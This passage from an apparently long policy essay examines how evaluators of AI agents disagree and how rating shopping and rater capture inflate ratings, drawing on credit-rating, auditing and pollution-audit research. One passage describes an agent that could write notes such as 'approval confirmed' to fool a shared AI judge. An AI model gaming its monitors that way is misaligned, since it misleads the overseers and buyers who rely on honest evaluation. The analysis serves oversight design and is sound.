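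| Category | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud avoidance | +10, weight 0.5 | −20, weight 0.5 |
| Following instructions | +20, weight 0.5 | +20, weight 0.3 |
| Running cost | Not assessed | −10, weight 0.2 |
| Overall rating | +15 | −6 |

The ratings are 21 points apart. Only B counts cost, which lowers B's rating by 2 points, so the difference in scope accounts for 2 points of the gap. Giving both evaluators the same weights in the categories they share isolates the effect of measurement. The average weights are 0.5 for fraud and 0.4 for instructions. The evaluators differ by 30 points on fraud and not at all on instructions, so measurement accounts for 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. The remaining 4 points come from the difference in weights. Berg and colleagues follow the same logic, but they estimate the common weights statistically.

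Most of this gap comes from measurement, even though the evidence is identical. In their data, "measurement" covers several problems that a log would separate. Evaluators may hold different facts, which a common log largely fixes. They may choose different indicators from the same facts, as A and B did. Or they may choose the same indicator but read the entries differently, such as when they disagree about whether an email from a manager counts as approval. The log doesn't resolve these last two kinds of disagreement, but it makes them visible, because anyone can trace 0.2% and 80% back to the payments behind them.

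Coding agents are a real example of how the choice of indicator can change an assessment. SWE-Bench tests whether an agent's software repair passes a set of automatic checks. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which the people who maintain such software, looking at the same code, would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed.

### How far readers of logs agree

Raw agreement between readers can mislead because most logs are uneventful. Two people who each flagged 10% of logs at random would agree on about 82% of them, mostly because neither had flagged them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

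Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had people sort the failures in agents' logs into 14 types, such as ignoring the task's requirements or stopping too early. Agreement between the readers was high, with a kappa of 0.88. An AI judge that had seen some examples reached 0.77 when compared with people. But the readers reached 0.88 by discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions over several rounds, which rival evaluators with private methods would not normally do.

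Agreement on causes is harder to reach. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave AI models logs of failures by teams of agents and asked which agent was to blame and at which step. The best method for each question matched the human answer 53.5% of the time on the agent but only 14.2% on the step. Newer models probably do better, but the question is still hard. In the invoice log, a reasonable person could argue that the decisive step was the ignored flag, the purchase order without approval or the payment itself.

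The study of τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test, lets us check both AI and human readers. If the researchers' final list of faulty tasks was right, at least ten of one AI judge's flags and eight of the other's were false alarms. After finishing, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another team had already found many of the same faults. The agreement is encouraging because neither team had set out to agree.

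Evaluators can rate the same conduct differently because their judges have different false alarm rates. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 logs contain a real violation, and that two evaluators use AI judges that each catch 18 of them. One judge also flags 3% of the clean logs, and the other flags 1%. The first evaluator reports a violation rate of about 4.7% and the second about 2.8%, while the true rate is 2%. A developer would prefer the second evaluator for its lower figure, although the difference comes only from its more accurate judge.

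Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing explicit rules for what counts, having people label some logs that nobody used to develop those rules, and publishing how often the AI judge gets them right. How accurate the judge needs to be depends on the purpose. An evaluator looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can tolerate false alarms because people can check every flag by hand. But to estimate a rate, an evaluator has to know how often the judge misses cases as well as how often it raises false alarms.

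Test scores also vary between the organisations that report them, although they look more objective than readings of logs. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

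Missing records may be part of the reason. For 96.5% of the results, the report omitted at least one setting needed to repeat the test. A common record would help even if it changed no scores, because readers could tell whether two organisations had run the same test.

### Evaluators that share an AI judge

Evaluators can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Few can afford to have people read thousands of long logs, so many will use AI judges, and they may well choose the same one. If two evaluators used different judges that each missed 10% of violations, and the judges' errors were independent, both would miss a given violation 1% of the time. If they used the same judge with the same instructions, both would miss it up to 10% of the time. Two clean ratings would then give a buyer little more evidence than one.

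Using different models helps less than this arithmetic suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Those questions had fixed answers, so the figure may not apply to judgments of logs, but it is a reason not to treat the verdicts of different AI judges as independent.

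A shared judge also gives a developer a single target. If an agent learned to write notes that led the judge to rate it more favorably, such as "approval confirmed", it could improve its standing with every evaluator at once. The different brands in the market would then, in effect, be using the same method. This would have the main weakness of a single regulator score, but no public body would be responsible for it.

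Evaluators should at least disclose which model reads the logs and what instructions it follows. It would also help if people read some of the logs, especially those the AI judge has passed, because the problems it missed will be in those.

### Telling useful disagreement from noise

Berg and colleagues consider differences of scope and weight legitimate, since investors care about different things. They see measurement differences as a problem if ratings are supposed to rest on facts that anyone can establish. This view is a good starting point for agents but a little too strict, because different measurements can each be useful. Evaluators A and B, for example, measured fraud avoidance differently. An insurer setting a premium for the coming year may want to know how much money has gone to fraudsters. A company about to let the agent pay larger invoices should care more about the ignored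 flags, because the agent's past losses may have depended a lot on luck.

The same can't be said of the evaluators who reported 4.7% and 2.8%, because no buyer needs the extra false alarms. Such noise confuses buyers and also lets developers pick the verdict that suits them.

A regulator could respond by making all evaluators use one method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings, arguing that it would make an imperfect measure permanent, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They prefer to standardise what companies disclose, and to make raters link their indicators to a common list of categories while leaving them free to choose their methods. For agents, each evaluator would define and publish separate results for categories such as fraud, obedience to instructions and cost. A buyer could then ignore the overall rating and apply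 its own weights.

Reporting results separately would probably make the disagreement look worse at first. In the ESG data, ratings of companies' overall environmental record had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for water alone, perhaps because errors in the parts partly cancel in the total. Buyers who looked only at the totals would not notice how unreliable the parts were.

Two evaluators, A and B, with access to the same logs can also find out which kind of disagreement they have. Each can rate a sample of logs twice, without seeing its earlier answers, to learn how often it disagrees with itself. Then they can exchange instructions. If B follows A's instructions and reaches A's rating, they disagree about what matters, and buyers can choose between them. If B reaches a different rating, either A's instructions are too vague or one of them is misreading the log, and neither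 rating deserves much confidence until they find out which. ESG raters could rarely run this test because most do not share their raw data.

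## How choosing among raters inflates ratings

In the last example, evaluators A and B reviewed the same 1,000 payments and rated the purchasing agent 21 points apart. A buyer who sees both ratings can ask why they differ. But if the developer decides which ratings to publish, the buyer will probably see only the higher one. This shopping for ratings inflates published ratings even when every evaluator is honest.

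### How rating shopping works

Economists have studied shopping most closely in credit ratings. A company that wants to sell a security can go through these steps:

1. It shows the security to several rating agencies.
2. Each agency analyses the security and tells the company what rating to expect.
3. The company hires the agency whose rating it prefers, and that agency publishes the rating.
4. The other agencies publish nothing, so investors may never learn that they looked.

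Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, cite an SEC finding that an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating. They also quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". Clarkson added that the market does not know which agencies saw a deal but were not hired to rate it.

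A developer of AI agents could do the same under confidential contracts. Suppose its purchasing agent deserves a score of 70, and three honest evaluators give it 66, 71 and 78. If the developer publishes only the 78, a buyer will think the agent is 8 points better than it is, even though the evaluator that gave that score believes it and may have good reasons for it.

Sometimes a developer can choose the right evaluator without a trial. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) simulated two evaluation companies that also sold training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the staff of one company and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the staff of the other. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both simulated companies then compared the two copies on 805 new queries.

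GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers in 60.9%. In Elo ratings, GPT-4o's judgments put the GPT-4o-trained copy ahead by 1003 to 996, and Claude's put the Claude-trained copy ahead by 1040 to 959. Either developer could have advertised a win by hiring the evaluator that preferred its model. The simulation used AI models in place of human experts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real evaluation companies. Still, the results didn't depend on deliberate bias, and a developer who knew each judge's preferences could have predicted both.

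Anthropic (2026) lists "evaluator shopping" among the risks of outside evaluation.

### A worked example

The following example is the author's own, and its figures are assumptions. Each evaluator's score has three parts:

score = true quality + evidence error + judgement error

Evidence error arises when the logs an evaluator reads are incomplete or unusually good or bad. Judgement error arises when the evaluator reads them too kindly or too harshly. Both errors are normally distributed (a bell curve) around zero, so no evaluator is biased. The standard deviation, a measure of the errors' typical size, is 6 points for evidence and 4 points for judgement. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(6² + 4²) = √52, or about 7.2 points.

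The developer approaches three evaluators, each of which gathers its own evidence, and publishes only the best score. On average, the highest of three draws from a normal distribution lies 0.846 standard deviations above the mean. The average inflation is therefore:

0.846 × √52 ≈ 6.1 points

Now suppose that all three evaluators use one common record. They share any evidence error, so it cannot make one score higher than another. Only their judgements differ, and the average inflation falls to:

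0.846 × 4 ≈ 3.4 points

Inflation grows with the number of evaluators that the developer tries:

| Evaluators approached | Average inflation with separate evidence | Average inflation with one common record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 6.2 |

A common record thus removes almost half of the inflation, which is an advantage of a public evidence standard. But if the record is as faulty as each evaluator's separate evidence, it makes the average of the three scores less accurate for a buyer who sees them all. With separate evidence, the errors partly cancel, and the average has a typical error of √(52 ÷ 3), or about 4.2 points. With a common record, the typical error rises to √(36 + 16 ÷ 3), or about 6.4 points, because averaging can't cancel an error that all three evaluators share.

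If the evidence standard also halves the evidence error, from 6 points to 3, the error of the average falls to about 3.8. If the evidence error under the standard were above about 3.5 points, buyers who see every score would be better off with three separate, less accurate investigations than with one official record.

The example also helps show who loses from shopping. If every developer tries three evaluators, all scores rise by about 6 points and the ranking stays roughly right. If only some do, a 70-point agent whose developer shops will on average outscore a 73-point agent whose developer hired one evaluator and published the result. If an insurer sets a pass mark of 75, shopping helps weak agents pass regardless of how many other developers shop.

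### Buyers who take ratings at face value

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009), models this statistical effect in a market. In the model, agencies give unbiased but imperfect estimates of an asset's quality. The seller can look at several ratings before choosing which to disclose, and investors take the disclosed ratings at face value.

Sellers gain more from shopping for ratings when the asset is complex. Agencies give a simple asset nearly the same rating, so a second opinion is hardly worth its price, but they disagree enough about complex assets to make shopping profitable. Ratings of complex securities could therefore have become inflated before the 2008 crisis without any agency lowering its standards. More competition makes this worse, because each new agency gives the seller another rating to choose from. AI agents are probably more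 like complex assets, since honest readers of the same logs can disagree widely.

Bolton and colleagues allow the agencies to lie as well. Their model, which appeared in a journal in 2012, works as follows:

- An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one sometimes does.
- An agency receives a signal about which it is, and the signal is right more often than not. The agency then reports "good" or "bad".
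- The seller sees the report and pays only if it wants the agency to publish.
- Some investors are trusting and believe every report. Others are sophisticated and understand the incentives of agencies and sellers.
- If an agency called an investment good against its own signal and the investment defaults, investors ignore that agency in future.

An agency inflates its report when the fee is larger than the future business it expects to lose. This is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer.

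Bolton and colleagues show that two rating agencies can leave the market worse off than one, even when both tell the truth. To see why, suppose that each agency's signal is independently right 80% of the time, a figure chosen here for illustration. With one agency, a bad investment gets a "good" report 20% of the time. With two, it gets at least one "good" report 36% of the time, since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

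When the two reports conflict, they cancel out, and the investment's chance of being good is 50%, the same as before anyone rated it. But the seller publishes only the good report, so trusting investors think the chance is 80%. The seller can then set a price that only trusting investors will pay, so sophisticated investors stay out and the second agency's information goes unused.

Two truthful agencies still do better than a single agency that inflates, so the model doesn't show that one rater is always best. The same conditions can lead to either outcome, though, only if few investors are trusting. The model also leaves out unsolicited ratings and any effect of competition on the quality of an agency's methods. But it shows that adding honest evaluators to a market can make buyers worse off if developers choose what to publish.

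The threat of competition can also distort ratings. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models an established rater that changes the weights it gives different signals to keep a rival out. The new rating gives managers less reason to improve the company, even if no rival ever enters. This theoretical result has not been tested directly, but an evaluator of AI agents could also be tempted to design its rating to keep rivals out.

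### Buyers who allow for shopping

In the worked example, a sophisticated buyer could correct the published score by subtracting 6.1 points, but only if the buyer knew that the developer had tried three evaluators. The right correction would be zero for one evaluator and 11.1 points for ten.

If buyers know which evaluators rated an agent, they also have reason to assume that any rating the developer withholds is bad. A developer with a mediocre rating would then rather publish it than let buyers assume it was worse, so in the end only the worst ratings stay hidden.

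*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping, and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) models rational investors who may not know whether a seller has other ratings. When the market knows that a rating exists, the seller has to disclose it. When investors are unsure, sellers can hide bad ratings. Investors allow for this and do not overpay on average, but the ratings are less informative, so some good projects go unfunded and some bad ones get funded. Even careful buyers therefore make worse choices between individual products.

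For AI agents, the number of attempts would be easy to disclose and useful to buyers who know how to interpret it, but a small company choosing a purchasing agent may not know how.

### Competition and inflation in credit ratings

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's rise as a serious third competitor in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. They used differences in Fitch's market share across industries and over time to measure how much competition the two older agencies faced in rating corporate bonds.

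As competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to bond yields, which reflect investors' view of risk, and worse at predicting default. These last two findings matter most because, if companies had simply become safer, ratings would have risen without becoming less informative.

But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

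Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, it is more likely that the agencies became more lenient to keep clients than that companies shopped for ratings. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all US corporate bonds as a matter of policy, so a company could not easily hide a bad rating given by either agency.

In *Tiebreaker*, Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann (2012) looked for shopping more directly by asking why companies already rated by Moody's and S&P would pay Fitch for a third rating. Fitch's rating seemed to add little information about default, and the pattern did not fit shopping. Regulations treat bonds differently above and below a certain grade, and Fitch's rating mattered mainly when Moody's and S&P put a bond on opposite sides of that line.

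Competition has also made ratings more informative in at least one market. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) studied S&P's entry into insurance company ratings, which the agency A.M. Best had long dominated. S&P set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar grade. The stronger insurers within each A.M. Best grade then sought a second rating from S&P to distinguish themselves from the weaker ones. They chose a stricter rater because their customers valued the stricter rating. Competing evaluators of AI agents could have the same effect if buyers knew which of them were strict.

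### Securities with one rating

Shopping for ratings was easier in structured finance, where sellers could often choose which agencies rated a deal. Banks divided each pool of loans or bonds into tranches, slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is one such security, often backed by mortgage bonds.

In November 2007 alone, agencies made more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, 2010) compares CDO tranches that had one rating with those that had more. By January 2008, agencies were more likely to have downgraded the tranches with one rating, especially those that only S&P had rated, and these downgrades tended to be more severe. We would expect this if sellers had approached several agencies and kept only the best rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz call the evidence suggestive,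 since tranches with one rating may have differed in other ways.

Other research suggests that agencies changed their own results. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency often gave AAA, the top grade, to a larger share of a CDO than its own model supported. These upward adjustments were larger for CDOs that did worse in the model, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. On average, the AAA tranches had only as much protection against losses as the agency's own standards required for BBB, several grades lower.

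Shopping alone can't produce this pattern, because picking among honest ratings does not change the results of any agency's model. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), a later paper by Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Tang, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which is the opposite of the effect shopping should have had. It also found that an agency tended to adjust its ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. So the agencies seem to have matched each other's leniency, and a second rating gave investors little protection at the top grade.

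In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defence of ratings that the rated company pays for, Mandel (2020) argues that research has found much less shopping than one might expect, and gives as the main reason that most bond buyers want ratings from more than one agency. Wanting more than one rating does help. In the worked example, if buyers insist on two ratings and average them, a developer that picks the best two of three gains about 3 points instead of 6.

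Mandel accepts that ratings shopping happens where a security has only one rating. One study he cites found that, among mortgage securities rated below AAA, those with a single rating had much higher losses than those with several. It also found that investors had demanded higher yields on the single-rated securities that later lost the most, so they seem to have partly anticipated the problem. Mandel concludes that the bias is partly self-correcting.

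He also shows that securities with higher ratings in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years. This is evidence that the grades were in the right order, but not that they were at the right level, because AAA securities can default less often than BBB ones even if every grade is too generous. Bond investors can demand a higher yield on a bond whose rating they doubt. A company that distrusts an AI agent's rating can ask for a discount, but unlike a bond investor, it has no market price from which to judge how far others share its doubts.

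### Many versions on one leaderboard

In a well-documented case, AI developers selected the best score by trying many models on one rater, rather than one model on many raters. The rater was Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

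*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some developers tested several unreleased versions privately and published a score only for the version they chose to release. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

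Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these developers and has its own models on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they submitted two copies of one Cohere model without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

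LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies scored within the expected margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is correct, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable with errors that large. But shopping depends on this random variation. If those margins are 95% intervals, a developer that submitted two identical copies and published the higher score would gain about 6 points on average.

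The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect for developers that test many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions but about 50 points from 20, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as visitors cast new votes on the released model.

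LMArena's estimate covers only the effect of luck. New votes will correct a lucky score, but if visitors really do prefer one of 27 versions, it will keep its lead. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the leaderboard helps developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely the visitors' votes match what other users need.

Llama 4 gives a reason to doubt LMArena's rankings. Meta entered an experimental version of its Maverick model on the leaderboard, and it reached second place. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly released version, which ranked around 32nd.

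A developer can also learn what a rater asks by taking private tests. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard. The experiment still suggests a risk for evaluators whose clients return many times with slightly different products.

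LMArena denies that it favours large developers. It says anyone may submit as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. In response to the criticism, it planned to state this rule explicitly and to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

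Singh and colleagues had also asked LMArena to publish every version's score, with no way to withdraw it, and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time per developer. LMArena's plan included neither. LMArena reports more than 300 pre-release tests and over 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*, so private testing is a large part of its work.

Developers could use the same tactic if a single regulator scored agents. They would have no other rater to try, but they could submit many versions of an agent and release the one with the best score.

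### Disclosing unused ratings

The mildest remedy is a public register of engagements. Before starting work, an evaluator would record the developer, the version of the agent and the date. The entry would later show whether the evaluator had published a rating. The European Union has a similar rule for credit rating agencies, which must disclose what companies have submitted to them for an initial review or a preliminary rating, even if the company then hires another agency.

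To correct a score, buyers need to know how many attempts it took to get it, and they can find that number in a register. The register doesn't show the missing ratings, and an engagement can go unfinished for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled product or a fee dispute, so evaluators should record why each engagement ended. California's agency could require this when it writes its criteria for designating IVOs.

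Publishing every result is a stronger remedy. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies under which sellers would pay for an agency's analysis whether or not they used the rating. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this payment rule removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but a seller can still ask it not to publish a bad one. If agencies must also disclose every rating a seller requested, sellers can no longer shop for ratings, and the market does as well as the agencies' information allows. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to work hard, so someone would have to check its methods.

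The main objection is that developers also use evaluations to find faults before release. If every early failure became public, some would test less. A reasonable compromise would let developers keep a limited number of diagnostic tests private, as long as each is on the register, and require that every rating of a version customers can buy be published. The rule would also have to cover ratings that circulate only privately, such as those some US insurers hold on their investments.

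Anthropic proposes that evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information. This would prevent a developer from suppressing an unfavourable review. The proposal covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but the same rule could apply to ratings of purchasing agents.

If developers have to disclose only final ratings, they will shop for a better rating before any rating is final. An evaluator could say over the phone that a score in the low sixties looks likely, and the developer could end the engagement before there was anything to disclose. A disclosure rule therefore needs to cover preliminary ratings, meaning any indication of the likely result. In 2009 the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose preliminary credit ratings, but it never adopted the rule. Bolton and colleagues expect informal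 discussions to continue under any such rule, and suggest that a regulator may have to audit the rating agencies.

Another approach is to repeat the evaluation on new evidence, as LMArena does by collecting new votes after release. In the worked example with separate evidence, about 4.2 of the 6.1 points of inflation come from lucky evidence and 1.9 from lenient judgement. If the chosen evaluator reads new logs, the 4.2 points disappear on average, but the 1.9 points remain if the evaluator is habitually lenient. With a common record, all 3.4 points come from leniency, so new logs may not help. Other evaluators would have to read the same logs to expose the leniency.

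A common logging schema could make one form of ratings shopping easier. If evaluators publish their methods, a developer can apply each method to its own logs and hire only the evaluator whose method gives the best score. The register would show a single engagement, and the evaluator would have no unused rating to disclose. Evaluators could keep some of their tests secret, but this would make their ratings harder for others to check. It would be more direct to take the choice away from the developer, for example by assigning evaluators at random, as Anthropic suggests for high-stakes cases.

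## What happens when the rated party chooses and pays

Rating shopping raises published ratings even when every evaluator reports what it believes. A paying client can also change what an evaluator reports. This is called rater capture, where a rater's judgement shifts to favour the parties it rates, usually because they choose or pay it.

Suppose an honest reading of the logs would give a purchasing agent 66 points, but the evaluator reports 74 because it wants next year's contract. The developer approached no other evaluator and published the only rating it received, so a register of engagements would not reveal the inflated score.

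An evaluator may be able to favor its client without writing anything false. In the example of 1,000 payments, one evaluator correctly reported a fraud failure rate of 0.2%, and another correctly reported that the agent ignored 80% of review flags. An evaluator that hopes to keep its client can choose the first measure and give respectable reasons for it. Capture is therefore hard to prove from a single rating, and the best evidence comes from comparing many ratings.

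### Enron's auditor

A client can pressure a rater through the fee, repeat business, side services and shared staff. All four were present when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Early in 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept Enron on. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Andersen staff had offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked for Andersen. When an Andersen specialist objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

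The case can't show which channel mattered most, since the audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to avoid a quarrel. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which placed its strictest limits on side services. Auditors may no longer keep an audit client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit, though they may still sell it tax advice if the board's audit committee approves. The independent directors on that committee, rather than the company's managers, now hire the auditor. But the company still pays and can rehire the same firm indefinitely.

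AI evaluators can have similar ties. If an evaluator helped design a harness's approval rules and the harness let the $45,000 invoice through, the evaluator would be judging its own work. Accenture, which is setting up an evaluation practice with Anthropic, also sells consulting to companies that deploy AI.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest test of whether different incentives produce more honest reports comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict, since an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

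Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost most auditors to take the samples and have a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system:

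1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again. These back-checks were unannounced and usually took place within two weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

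The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers had engineers take new measurements at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems.

| Readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
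| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come only from bringing in more honest firms.

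Plants under the new system then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limits.

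Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. They argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the money and still take a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business, which would work against the back-checks.

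As a rough illustration, suppose a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 a year and would normally stay for five years, so the client is worth $1 million. If a bad rating makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, an honest bad rating costs the evaluator $500,000 on average. Suppose also that an overseer re-examines one rating in five and always recognises a dishonest one. Being caught would have to cost the evaluator more than $2.5 million for honesty to be more profitable. If the developer can't choose its evaluator, most of that $500,000 loss disappears, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

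### From smokestacks to AI agents

In 2015, Gujarat made random assignment its general policy, using software so that neither officials nor auditors choose who audits a plant. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment and bar auditors from checking reports they prepared themselves. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and some passages still refer to audits assigned by a project's owner. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

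With an AI agent's complete log, a second evaluator can repeat the first one's work on the same evidence, as the engineers did with a water sample from a polluting plant. But honest evaluators can still disagree about whether the agent should have stopped and asked for help, whereas a water sample has a true level of pollution.

Accuracy bonuses for AI evaluators should therefore depend on facts, such as whether the agent received the review flag and whether anyone approved the payment. If evaluators earned bonuses for agreeing with the back-checker's opinions, they would soon all use the back-checker's method.

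Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 firms audited the plants in the first year, and more wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Random assignment would be harder in AI, where qualified evaluators are scarce. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would probably suit complicated agents.

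The reduction in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Gujarat's plants expected truthful reports to lead to penalties, while a developer that receives a poor voluntary rating may lose only a few sales. Even though the law required reports, between a quarter and a third of plants submitted none in a given year, with little difference between the two systems. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the back-checkers.

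### When inspectors compete for customers

Competition can make capture worse, as the market for vehicle emissions tests in New York State suggests. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price. Drivers whose cars fail can go to another garage, and garages earn far more from repairs over the years than from a test.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points, after controlling for neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this increase amounts to roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

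The researchers did not watch anyone cheat. They inferred it from where the effect appeared:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- New garages, which needed customers and could not offer a discount, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.
- Nearby rivals raised pass rates for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect for newer cars, whose results were harder to manipulate.

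The last finding comes from a rule that made the test more likely to catch hidden faults on newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for some distance. The test allowed two unready indicators on older cars but only one on newer cars.

This supports a public evidence standard for AI agents, because competition did much less damage where the evidence was harder to fake. But an emissions test ends in a pass or a fail under fixed rules, whereas an evaluator with a perfect log of an agent's actions could still judge them leniently. New York's experience also shows that fixing the fee does not remove the pressure to be lenient if customers can still choose the inspector.

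### S&P's change of customer

Until the 1970s, investors paid for credit ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Then the agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. Moody's switched before S&P did, so for a few years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

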